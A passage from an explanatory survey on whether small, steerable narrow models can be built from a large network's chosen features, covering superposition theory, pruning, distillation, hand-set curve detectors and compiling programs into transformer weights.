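# Building small, efficient, steerable models from chosen features: prospects and obstacles

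## What it would mean to build a model from chosen features

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text across a very wide range of documents. A model used as a coding assistant therefore also contains information about Roman history and recipes, even if the programmer only needs code. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) starts from this case. At present, the most competent systems in any one domain are fairly competent in every domain.

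The capabilities a user doesn't need still take up memory and computation. A model with a billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, fills two gigabytes of memory. In the ordinary dense design, nearly all of those weights enter the calculation for every word fragment the model reads or writes. When the model writes a sorting function, the user's machine therefore also loads and multiplies by whatever share of the weights serves recipes.

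Some researchers hope that understanding a network's internals would let a developer keep only the wanted parts, or assemble wanted parts into a new network, to get a model that is smaller, more efficient and easier to control. Michaud and colleagues call a model "narrow" if it is strong in one domain and not in others. They see a possible gain in safety as well as efficiency, since a narrow model may lack dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons, and may be easier to understand and verify. Most domain-specific models today are instead general models that a developer has trained a little further on the domain, which leaves most of their general knowledge in place.

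### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the one before. Language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones.

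Training starts from random weights. The training program computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions were from the real text. It then calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats. Nobody decides what a given neuron should do, so people have to find out afterwards. Researchers try to do this in the field of mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that humans can understand.

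The field's basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents and uses. An image model might have a feature for the presence of a curve, and a code model might have one for whether the current character is inside a quoted string. A circuit is the set of connected components that computes one behaviour from features. For example, to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, a model needs a feature for being inside a string, another for which kind of mark opened it, and components that carry both to where the model chooses the next character.

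The terms "feature" and "circuit" are both less precise than they sound. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. A circuit is only one of several ways to model a network. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers in the 1990s described small recurrent networks as machines that step through a finite list of states.

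Developers can already get a small model out of a large one by pruning or distillation. Pruning permanently removes components or weights from a trained network. In a simple version, the developer switches off one component at a time (an ablation), measures how much the loss on the wanted kind of data changes, and deletes the components that affect it least. Distillation trains a separate, small network to imitate the large one's output probabilities. If the large model gives 70% to one continuation and 25% to another, the small one learns to reproduce both numbers, which provide more information than the single correct answer would. Pruning away some abilities while keeping others is harder because, unlike distillation, it depends on where those abilities sit in the large network.

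Michaud and colleagues observe that narrowing a model would be trivial if some neurons held the circuitry for code and others held the recipes. Trained networks are seldom so neatly divided. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. Networks also typically use distributed representations, in which many components together encode one feature and each component helps encode others. One proposed cause is superposition. A layer with a thousand neurons has a thousand dimensions, but it can store more than a thousand features if they have overlapping directions. The overlap is tolerable because only a few features are active at any moment. Ordinary training may also contribute, because it doesn't reward keeping features separate. Either way, deleting one neuron can damage many features slightly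 and remove none of them.

### Where the hope comes from

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes an early version of this idea. Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, saw four ways in which understanding networks could help with safety. He ranked auditing as the most important, followed by what he called deliberate design, in which engineers would improve a model by understanding why it worked rather than by trying techniques and keeping whatever scored well on benchmarks. Part of the work would be to catalogue circuits that recur across networks, such as the one image models use to detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the two.

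Olah did not think this was close. In the comments under Hubinger's post, he confirmed the summary but called ordinary machine learning and automated search over network designs "formidable competitors" to principled design. His best example of success was a fix for checkerboard patterns in generated images, which helped models do what their builders intended more than it raised benchmark scores. Gabriel Goh, a colleague on the team, added that an interpretable version of a network would have to be a drop-in replacement, with no effect on final accuracy, though weights that made no difference to accuracy could be removed. The team was not interested in an interpretable approximation, whereas most work on compression accepts a small loss of quality.

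Four years later, Olah (2023) wrote little about building models in *Interpretability Dreams*. The essay's stated goal is safety, in particular claims of the form "a model will never lie", and superposition is the obstacle. The closest it comes to design is a speculation that complex circuits may need simpler ones as stepping stones. Olah imagines a graph that records which circuits depend on which, how much of the network's capacity each takes up, and how much each lowers the loss. He wanted the graph to explain how networks learn and why larger ones do better. A developer could also use it to weigh the capacity each circuit takes up against how much it lowers the loss, though that use is an extrapolation from the essay.

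In their review, Sharkey and colleagues discuss efficiency more directly. Understanding how a model produces its output could show developers which parts of the computation they can skip without changing the result. It could improve distillation by showing what the small model still lacks. It could also help people combine what different models have learned, by merging their weights or moving representations from one to another. If researchers learned to divide trained networks into their natural parts, they might also learn to train networks that come already divided, or "pre-carved". Sharkey and colleagues present these as open problems and warn that knowledge and capabilities may belong to large, overlapping mechanisms, which would make them hard to isolate as discrete parts.

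The most recent statement is *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in early 2026 by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. It is about choosing what a model learns from each piece of training data. Its worked example is a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire takes the change that one text would make to the model and measures how far it points along each of many labelled features. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. A developer can then see "pirate speech" and "arithmetic" as separate entries and keep only the arithmetic.

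Simply deleting the pirate direction from the update fails, because the model learns the same behaviour by another route. Goodfire reports that other algorithms do work, so far mostly for selective learning and unlearning and for rewiring small circuits. Its essay expressly rejects writing networks by hand. Goodfire wants to control training while leaving the network the same size.

The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) shows a similar shift towards training. It describes models that are interpretable by design as a particularly important direction. Training would make these models sparse or modular, provided that this did not reduce their capability much.

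### Four requirements

For the coding assistant without Roman history and recipes, the hope breaks down into four requirements:

1. Developers can identify the parts that produce the wanted behaviour.
2. They can remove the other parts without harm to what remains.
3. They can combine parts and predict the result.
4. The finished model is smaller, cheaper or more controllable than an ordinary small model of equal quality.

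Identifying the components behind a skill requires a causal test, which means changing a component and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Labelling components by when they are active is not enough, because a component may be active whenever the input is Python and still contribute nothing to the prediction of Python. Clean removal must preserve the coding ability and really eliminate the recipes. A skill that returns after a few steps of further training was never removed in any sense that matters for safety. When two skills share components, these requirements conflict, because changing the shared components enough to remove one skill damages the other.

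The need for parts to combine predictably is easy to overlook when thinking only about cutting parts out of a model. Parts that work alone can interfere once they share a network. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent writes new skills directly into the weights of a small language model. During development, one added module had a gate that opened at every line break, which broke another module that kept track of objects. The experimenters then allowed a module into the combined model only if it changed none of the existing modules' predictions on their practice sets. This rule screens out bad combinations by testing them, which is much weaker than knowing beforehand which parts will work together.

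Of these requirements, researchers are most likely to omit the comparison with an ordinary small model. Sharkey and colleagues relay the criticism that interpretability researchers have too often left out baselines that don't use interpretability and have judged their tools by a standard of their own. A narrow coding model one-fifth the size of its parent is less impressive if distillation can produce a model of the same size that writes equally good code. The comparison must also hold quality equal, because almost any network can be made smaller if worse output is acceptable.

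Small size, efficiency and steerability are also separate goals, and a method may achieve one without the others. A mixture of experts is a network whose layers contain many small subnetworks, only a few of which process each word fragment. It needs little computation for its size, but all the experts normally have to be held in memory. Distillation produces a small model that needs little computation, but that model may be as opaque as its teacher. Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, for example by adding a fixed list of numbers that represents a concept, and it removes no weights. It can even make the whole system larger, because a sparse autoencoder, one source of these lists, usually has more parameters than the layer it describes.

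### The argument from size

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) use the link between understanding a model and simplifying it to argue against the whole field. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person could hold in mind would run to about a paragraph, less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, somebody could presumably build a far simpler and more efficient model that did the same, and the terabytes would never have been needed. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, as saying that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. On this view, the size of working models is evidence that no short explanation of them exists.

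This is a good argument against a paragraph-long explanation, but a weaker one against a useful narrow model. A terabyte is a billion times larger than a kilobyte, and a developer might be very happy with a model ten times smaller. According to Hubinger, Olah expected that a network turned back into readable code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, with millions of lines, and that people could still understand it. The objection doesn't apply to an explanation of that length. But such an explanation also gives no particular reason to expect that the model could be made small, so anyone who defends interpretability this way has given up part of the hope.

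Hendrycks and Hiscott's second point, about edge cases, is harder to answer. Compression keeps the general pattern and loses the exceptions, and much of a large model's size may go toward handling situations that no simple rule covers. Risks also tend to arise in those situations. The coding assistant, for example, might be asked to convert dates from the Roman calendar or scale the quantities in a recipe database. It would then need knowledge that looked irrelevant when the developer decided what to include, and a test on typical code would not show that this knowledge was missing.

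They favour a top-down approach, representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and amplifies or suppresses them without determining what each neuron does. In support, they cite the observation that models often keep much of their behaviour after entire layers are removed. They take this to mean that the organisation among components matters more than any single component. The observation also suggests that some layers could be dropped to make a model smaller, and that one can apparently discover this without knowing anything about features. Representation engineering itself bears only on steerability and does not reduce the model's size.

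### Many circuits or one algorithm

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue about the model as a whole. Michaud and colleagues have a more limited hope, that a network's computation on any particular task can be reduced to something simpler than what it does across all its data, which might then fit into a much smaller network. Whether it would fit depends on how general models get their abilities, a question they raise but leave open. A general model may rely on many diverse task-specific circuits, in which case a developer could in principle transfer the relevant ones and get a specialist as competent as the original. Or its intelligence may come from a single unified algorithm that it applies to everything, in which case a narrow model as strong as the general one could be very hard to make.

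Mechanistic interpretability tends to assume the first picture. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says the field rests on the assumptions that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain the network's behaviour, and that a sparse subset of the network executes this algorithm. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) counts locality, the idea that features and circuits belong to particular subsets of components, among the core assumptions that still need a formal statement. Sharkey and colleagues, however, trace the field's interest in mechanisms to a hypothesis that suggests the opposite, that networks generalise because they share computation between cases. If this sharing is what makes large models good, a part that can be cleanly separated may not be one that contributes much to their performance.

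If the model is a stock of circuits, a developer who narrows the coding assistant's job from all text to code, and then to Python, should be able to shrink the network at each step without making it worse at what remains. If one algorithm produces most of the model's abilities, the network should shrink only until that algorithm is all that remains, and dropping the recipes would save little. It seems more likely that the truth is in between, and that a developer can drop facts but must keep machinery that every domain uses. Olah's dependency graph would fit this if many complex circuits grew out of the same few simple ones. The size of the narrowest good model would then depend mostly on how much of the network those shared circuits take up.

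## What theory says about separating features that share neurons

A developer who wants to keep a network's code features and drop its recipe features needs to know how tightly the two are packed together. Nobody can check this directly in a large language model, because there is no list of its true features. Theorists therefore invent tasks whose features they choose. They can then work out how many features a network of a given size can hold, and how much smaller it could be if it held fewer.

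### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the standard example. They start with a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a middle layer h of only m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it as x′:

h = Wx

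x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the weight table W is the direction that represents feature i in the middle layer, so h is the sum of the directions of all active features, each scaled by its feature's strength. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h and Wᵢ (multiplying them entry by entry and summing), adds a constant bᵢ, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with errors on more important features counting more.

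Without the ReLU, a network with m dimensions does best by giving each of the m most important features its own dimension and ignoring the rest. Its loss has two parts. The first, the sum of Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, falls as the network represents more features at full length. The second, the sum of Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)² over pairs of features, rises when two features' directions are not at right angles. Elhage and colleagues call these feature benefit and interference. In the linear network, the benefit of representing an extra feature never outweighs the interference it adds.

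A ReLU can remove the interference between features that share a dimension. Suppose the network stores two features in a single dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. When only the +1 feature is active, its own readout is 1 and the other readout is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so both features are read correctly. The two cancel only when both are active. If they are active independently, that happens on one input in 10,000 when each is active 1% of the time, but on a quarter of inputs when each is active half the time.

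Trained networks behaved accordingly. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept only the two most important features. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. The arrangement changed abruptly as features became rarer. Elhage and colleagues find this somewhat hopeful because it suggests that superposition disappears completely under some conditions. They could eliminate it in the toy models by penalising the total activation of the middle layer, but this increased the loss.

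### How much interference there is

In a layer with many dimensions, random directions are a convenient substitute for trained ones. Suppose u is a fixed direction and v is a random one, both of length 1, in m dimensions. Their dot product is v's component along u. If u is one of m perpendicular axes, the squares of v's components along those axes add up to 1. Since v is equally likely to point in any direction, each square averages 1/m, so the dot product has a typical size of 1/√m.

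If k features are active at strength 1, the readout of any other feature includes k of these dot products, with random signs. They partly cancel, so their sum is typically about √(k/m) in size. With m = 1,000 and k = 10, this noise is 0.1, compared with a reading of 1 for an active feature.

The total number of features, n, does not appear in this formula because silent features add no noise. They matter only because each one adds a readout that could be wrong. Suppose a feature counts as present when its readout exceeds 0.5, which is five times the typical noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, a silent feature's readout exceeds 0.5 about three times in ten million. With 10,000 features, about one input in 350 produces at least one false alarm, and with 500 features, about one in 7,000 does.

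Each of the 1,000 neurons holds, on average, a thousandth of the squared length of every feature's direction, so deleting 100 neurons weakens all the features by about a tenth. Once the readouts are rescaled, the noise rises only from 0.1 to 0.105. This may partly explain why pruning can work without any knowledge of features. It is also why deleting neurons would not selectively remove the recipes.

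Erasing directions is more selective, but only for small numbers of features. If a developer erases the direction of one recipe feature, every other feature loses about a thousandth of its squared length, a negligible loss. Erasing 500 directions removes half the squared length. Erasing 9,500 random directions would erase the code features too, because those directions span the whole thousand-dimensional space. To drop most of what a layer holds, the developer would have to re-encode the wanted features in a smaller layer and rewrite all the weights into and out of it.

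Elhage and colleagues observed that their networks often gave perpendicular directions to features that tend to occur together, so trained directions are not quite random. If language models do the same, code features overlap less with one another and more with features from other domains, which are inactive while the model reads code. This helps accuracy, but it puts the overlap between the features a developer would want to separate.

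### What dropping features would save

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives an estimate of the width a layer needs. If k of n features are active at once, the number of measurements needed grows like k ln(n/k), which is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose the k active features.

For 10,000 features with 10 active, the formula gives a width of 10 ln 1,000, or about 69 units. For 500 features with the same number active, it gives 10 ln 50, or about 39, so dropping 95% of the features reduces the width by only 43%. Both widths leave out a constant multiplier, which cancels in the comparison.

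The saving is larger if k falls as well. With 5 active features out of 500 the figure is 23, and with 2 it is 11. In the toy data of Elhage and colleagues, each feature is active independently with the same probability, so dropping 95% of the features cuts both the average number active and the width needed by 95%. This fits their finding that, at a given sparsity, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features learned. A coding assistant is probably different, because when it reads Python the recipe features are already inactive and the ten active features are ones the developer means to keep. In that case k stays at about 10, and a 43% saving is the better guess.

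Giving each of the 500 kept features its own dimension would take 500 units, thirteen times the 39 that the formula gives. But the formula leaves out a constant, which matters here. With the simple threshold readout described above, a developer could narrow the 1,000-unit layer only to about 770 units while holding false alarms at one input in 350. A layer with one unit per feature would be smaller and have no interference. Better decoding, or better directions than random ones, would reduce the width the shared layer needs. It is therefore unclear whether keeping features separate makes a sufficiently narrow model any larger, though it almost certainly does for a model with millions of features.

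Separation might also make a model easier to control. In the toy models, small overlaps between features let an attacker disturb one feature by slightly changing others, and vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues add that the basic constraint on a model is the amount of arithmetic it does, rather than its number of neurons. If a model did arithmetic only for its active neurons, a developer could split a shared neuron into dedicated ones without adding computation, so the model would take more memory but run no slower.

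### Computing with shared features

A network has to combine features as well as store them. Closing a quoted string, for example, depends on two features at once. Theorists usually model such combinations as the logical AND of two features, which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

The obvious way to compute "A and B" for every pair of features is to give each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With 100 features, this takes 4,950 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a method that needs far fewer. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and set its constant to −1, so that it responds when at least two features in its subset are active. To read off "A and B", they average all the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B. If both features are active, all of these neurons respond.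 Otherwise, only the few whose subsets contain some other active pair respond, and the average stays close to zero.

Their guarantees assume that features are either on or off, that at most k are on at once, and that n is large. They also require a weighted sum of the neurons to give every AND to within an error ε on every input. The bounds are as follows, where Õ means "at most of this order, ignoring powers of the logarithm of n":

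- If each input feature has its own dimension and k is fixed, Õ(1/ε²) neurons are enough for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
- If the inputs are themselves in superposition and k is fixed, Õ(√n/ε²) neurons are enough. The paper's abstract quotes a looser figure, Õ(n^(2/3)).
- A deep circuit with n features in each layer, at most k of them on, fits into a network of width Õ(n^(2/3)k²) with twice as many layers. The result is correct on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

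The deep network needs twice the layers because every other layer cleans up the interference before it can accumulate. If trained networks do something similar, they would absorb small disturbances and react sharply to larger ones. A developer who removed components one at a time might see no damage at first and then a sudden failure. Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence of this from GPT-2 small, an early language model, whose outputs barely change after small shifts to its activations.

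They also prove that a random, untrained layer already makes all of these ANDs readable. So being able to read a feature from a network's activations is poor evidence that the network uses it, which is another reason to require causal tests when deciding which parts to keep.

These constructions show that a small network exists for the task. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a lower bound on how small it can be. The network must compute F chosen ANDs, each of two input features, in a given order. The architecture is the same for every choice of ANDs, so each choice needs different parameters. The number of bits in the parameters must therefore be at least the logarithm of the number of possible choices, which is Ω(F log F), where Ω means "at least of this order".

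The bound holds for any architecture and activation function, even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is less than half. If the weight matrices are square and each weight has a constant number of bits, the network needs Ω(√(F log F)) neurons. A layer of m neurons can therefore compute at most O(m²/log m) functions, although it can store a number of features that grows exponentially with m.

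Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to these limits. It uses O(√F log F) neurons (the abstract has the slightly smaller √(F log F)), O(F log² F) parameters and a constant number of layers. It makes no errors as long as the number of active inputs stays below a fixed limit, which is two in the main proof.

The results of Hänni and colleagues are consistent with the lower bound. Computing the AND of every pair is one fixed task, so the network needs no parameters to specify which ANDs to compute. Adler and Shavit's network does need parameters for this, and also to pass the chosen ANDs on in compact form.

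If a real network were near these limits, its parameter count would shrink slightly faster than the number of functions it had to compute. The table applies the formulas, without their constants, to a cut from 10,000 functions to 500.

| Task of the layer | Quantity | For 10,000 | For 500 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store features, always 10 active | Width, k ln(n/k) | 69 | 39 | 43% |
| Store features, active number falls in proportion | Width, k ln(n/k) | 69 | 3.5 | 95% |
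| Compute functions | Width, √(F ln F) | 303 | 56 | 82% |
| Compute functions | Parameters, F ln F | 92,000 | 3,100 | 97% |

The case for narrow models looks much better here than it did for storage alone. The lower bound also gives a theoretical reason to make them. Adler and Shavit point out that neither pruning nor distillation can compress a network below this bound while keeping all its functions. A narrow model can be smaller because it keeps only some of them.

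The gain depends on how many functions can actually be removed. F has to include every intermediate step that the wanted behaviour relies on. If code needs 6,000 of the 10,000 functions because it shares many steps with other domains, the parameter count falls by only about 43%.

The theory also doesn't show how to turn the large network into the small one by deletion. In Adler and Shavit's main construction, each function has an "output channel", a random subset of neurons that receives both of the function's inputs. Because these channels overlap, a developer who knew them could remove one function cleanly from the weights, but other functions would still use every neuron, so the layer would stay as wide. To make it narrower, the developer would have to assign new channels to the remaining functions. According to Adler and Shavit, later work found the same kind of channel in small networks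 trained in the ordinary way.

Widely used features are harder to handle. The construction needs a different code for any input that affects more than F^(1/4) outputs, because too many channels would otherwise overlap. With F = 10,000 functions, the threshold is ten outputs. A feature that marks text inside a quoted string could easily affect more than that.

Researchers still disagree about how often training leads to computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation* (2025) criticises earlier toy models because most of their computation was trivial and their middle layers were narrower than their inputs. Such models make it hard to distinguish computation in superposition from "compressed computation", in which a network handles more functions than it has neurons by some other means. Bhagat and colleagues concluded in a 2025 workshop paper that compressed computation is probably not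 superposition. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) disagrees for networks trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large mistakes more than many small ones. The answer may therefore depend on the loss, and language models normally train on neither squared nor fourth-power error.

### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that polysemantic responses alone do not reveal their cause. The discussion so far has assumed that neurons respond to several features because the layer has fewer dimensions than features. To show that a layer with m dimensions holds more than m features, a researcher has to recover more than m features from it with a stated method, not just label its neurons.

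Some layers look mixed only because their axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues give the example of the residual stream, the running total that a language model's layers read from and add to. If we rotated all the activations there and reversed the rotation in the weights that read them, the model's outputs would stay the same. Such a layer has no "privileged basis", meaning that nothing encourages features to line up with individual units. Looking along other directions separates these features and requires no training.

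A ReLU creates a privileged basis because it acts on each neuron separately, but rare features can still fail to align with single neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. When the inputs were always active, each neuron responded to one input. When each input was active 10% of the time, a few neurons mixed inputs slightly, and at 0.1% all the neurons mixed them heavily. Because these networks have fewer neurons than inputs, a developer who wants to separate the features has to widen the network or accept a higher loss.

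*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that features can also come to share a neuron by accident, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. The random starting weights may make one neuron the best match for two unrelated features. Training then strengthens both matches, especially if regularisation (a penalty that keeps activations small or sparse) or noise in the neurons favours using few neurons per feature.

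This can happen often. With m neurons, any two features have a 1 in m chance of starting out closest to the same one. With 500 features and 1,000 neurons, there are about 125,000 pairs of features, so about 125 pairs start with a shared neuron. In a simple model, roughly half of these keep sharing it, because the two features push the neuron in opposite directions and the ReLU hides the conflict. Doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of such pairs, so a developer who provided more than enough neurons for every kept feature could still end up with dozens of shared neurons.

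This effect depends on the two features almost never occurring together. If they often occurred together, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training would move them to separate neurons. Unrelated features in a language model probably coincide only rarely, so the effect may occur there too, but its size in large models is unknown. If it is common, narrow models could benefit, because different starting weights or a different penalty might remove the mixing with little loss of performance. Lecomte and colleagues call for measurements of this trade-off.

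Some of the apparent mixing may come from how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) notes that earlier work did not check whether the inputs that activate a neuron contain the same word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may only be detecting the word. Sparse autoencoders can also introduce mixing of their own, which *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes to features that are often active together. Such features must be common in a narrow domain like code.

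### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose a cause that would be harder to fix. They question the common belief that a network's internal representation must improve as its performance does. According to their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, ordinary training tends to fracture what should be one function into redundant pieces in different places. These pieces also become entangled with pieces of other functions, so behaviours that should be independent affect one another. The idea goes back to observations in neuroevolution, where programs breed networks by mutation and selection.

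On this view, a network can solve its task perfectly and still be badly organised. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the problem in causal terms, saying that two representations may be equivalent on every observed input and still differ when somebody intervenes on them. Two coding models could therefore pass the same tests, but only one might still code well after its knowledge of recipes is removed, and no benchmark of normal use would show in advance which one.

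Fracture and superposition both predict polysemantic neurons, but they have nearly opposite implications for model size. If neurons are scarce, as superposition assumes, training should favour computing each function once and compactly, so a well-trained network should have little waste. If representations are fractured, the network holds redundant copies, and a developer could make it smaller by merging them without losing any ability. However, removing an ability would require finding every copy. If the developer deleted only the most active one, the skill might seem to be gone and then return with a little further training.

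The two problems also have different remedies. Widening a network relieves a shortage of neurons, but neither widening it nor changing its axes unites the pieces of a fractured function. Kumar and colleagues' argument suggests changing the training process, perhaps by teaching simple regularities before their combinations. That would be much more expensive than editing a finished network, and it would not help a developer who has only the finished network.

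The hypothesis may not describe language models well. A large model learns from far more varied data than a small network with a single objective, and it has too little capacity to learn everything in that data. Sharing one circuit among many cases saves capacity, so training should favour it. The idea that networks generalise because they share computation, which Sharkey and colleagues trace in the history of the field, also counts against widespread fracture. But the capacity argument assumes that gradually adjusting the weights can merge two circuits once both work. If each circuit already lowers the loss in its own setting, there may be little pressure to combine them. Large models probably contain both widely shared circuits and redundant ones, but nobody has measured the proportions.

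### From idealised models to language models

Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what carries over from their toy models to real networks. One difficulty is that the proofs assume features are either on or off, and sparse, meaning that few are on at once. Hänni and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse at all. They also allow that their whole way of looking at neural computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

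The formulas also describe how quantities grow, and they leave out factors that can be very large. With m input features, Adler and Shavit's construction needs an extra factor of order v2ᵛ log m to allow v active inputs instead of two. For ten active inputs, v2ᵛ alone is about 10,000, so the construction doesn't guarantee a small network in realistic conditions. The lower bound still holds, though it is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

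The main constructions leave out attention, which moves information between words, and quantities that vary continuously, such as how formal a text is. There is also no agreed number to put into the formulas. Adler and Shavit cite a study that found about twelve million interpretable features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's researchers thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of the full count. The formulas can't predict the size of a narrow coding model without a count of the functions that code needs and of how many of them other domains also use.

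## Networks whose weights are written by hand or compiled from programs

For a few simple tasks, people know the whole algorithm and can set a network's weights by hand, but nobody knows how many functions a coding assistant needs. A network built by hand shows that an architecture of its size can do the task. It doesn't show that training would find those weights or that anyone could extract them from a larger model.

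### Curve detectors set by hand

InceptionV1, an image classifier, has ten neurons in its fifth convolutional layer that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the network builds them. Early filters respond to edges, later neurons combine edges into lines, and the curve detectors combine lines and simpler curves. Each curve detector has positive weights from the line detectors that match the curve's direction at each point along it. An arch detector, for example, has positive weights from detectors for a rising line on the left, a flat line at the top and a falling line on the right. Rotating this pattern gives the weights for the other orientations, so a short Python program could fill in about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons.

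Cammarata and colleagues put these weights into a blank network and showed the same synthetic curves to it and to InceptionV1. The hand-set neurons responded much like InceptionV1's across a range of curve sizes and orientations. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical analysis, concludes that the researchers correctly identified how this part of InceptionV1 works.

That is good evidence for the first requirement, identifying the parts. It falls short of the drop-in replacement Goh had asked for, because the test measured how closely the copies resembled the originals on drawn curves, not InceptionV1's accuracy on photographs with the copies installed. The copies also lacked the originals' tolerance of different colours and textures, so the explanation covered the main pattern in 50,000 weights but left out details that matter in real images.

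Copying neurons also copies the network's choice of units, which may not be the best one. According to *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), the curve neurons cover the range of orientations coarsely and leave gaps. A single learned block of several directions covers all the orientations as one connected region. A designer who started from the task might therefore store the angle itself and need fewer than ten units.

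### From a short program to weights

Cammarata and colleagues had to extract their algorithm from a trained network, whereas a compiler starts with the algorithm. In 2021 Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, the design behind most language models. Some RASP operations compute a value at each position from other values at the same position, which can be done by a feed-forward block, the layer of neurons that processes each position separately. Other operations select a set of positions and average a value over them, which an attention head can do. In 2023 Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

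The following program reports, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x   = (tokens == "x")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
share  = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

Suppose the input is "a x x b". The compiler gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the running total that the layers share. Each possible letter and each position has one dimension, as do `is_x` and `share`. The embedding table converts each input letter into numbers by putting a 1 in that letter's dimension.

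The first line of the program becomes a feed-forward neuron. It reads the "letter is x" dimension and writes its value to `is_x`, which gives 0, 1, 1, 0 over the four positions.

The other two lines become an attention head. Its weights give a pair of positions a large score, such as 100, if the second position is at or before the first, and zero otherwise. The head then exponentiates the scores and scales them into attention weights that add up to 1, so positions with a score of zero get almost no weight. At the third position, the first three positions get a weight of one third each. The head averages `is_x` with these weights and writes the result to `share`, which becomes 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

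Every number in the resulting network has a known meaning, and removing the program's variables one by one would have predictable effects. But the network needs many dimensions. Even this tiny program, with three letters and four positions, needs at least nine to produce a single number. Later compilers use dimensions more sparingly. ALTA turns each rule in its feed-forward step into one dimension of the weight tables, but it originally used a separate dimension for every possible value of a category. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modifies ALTA to store a yes-or-no variable in one dimension instead of two.

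Lindner and colleagues also compressed a compiled network into fewer dimensions by freezing its weights and training a matrix to shrink the residual stream while preserving the output. The matrix dropped features that the program didn't need, such as which letter was present when it wasn't an "x". As the number of dimensions fell, other features came to share dimensions, for the reasons that toy models of superposition had suggested. Features that start out perfectly separated can therefore lose that separation when training favors using fewer dimensions.

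In principle, compilers can turn a very wide range of algorithms into networks. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) provides code that converts Turing machines, simple abstract computers that can express any algorithm, into working transformers that write out their intermediate steps. Its tests used small, randomly generated machines. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) finds that, in practice, the field is still severely limited in the size of programs and the variety of operations it can compile.

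### Compiling into an existing language model

Tracr's networks contain only the compiled program. A developer who wants a language model with one exact skill would have to add the program to weights that already do something else. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) does this without any training for addition, subtraction and multiplication of numbers with up to six digits.

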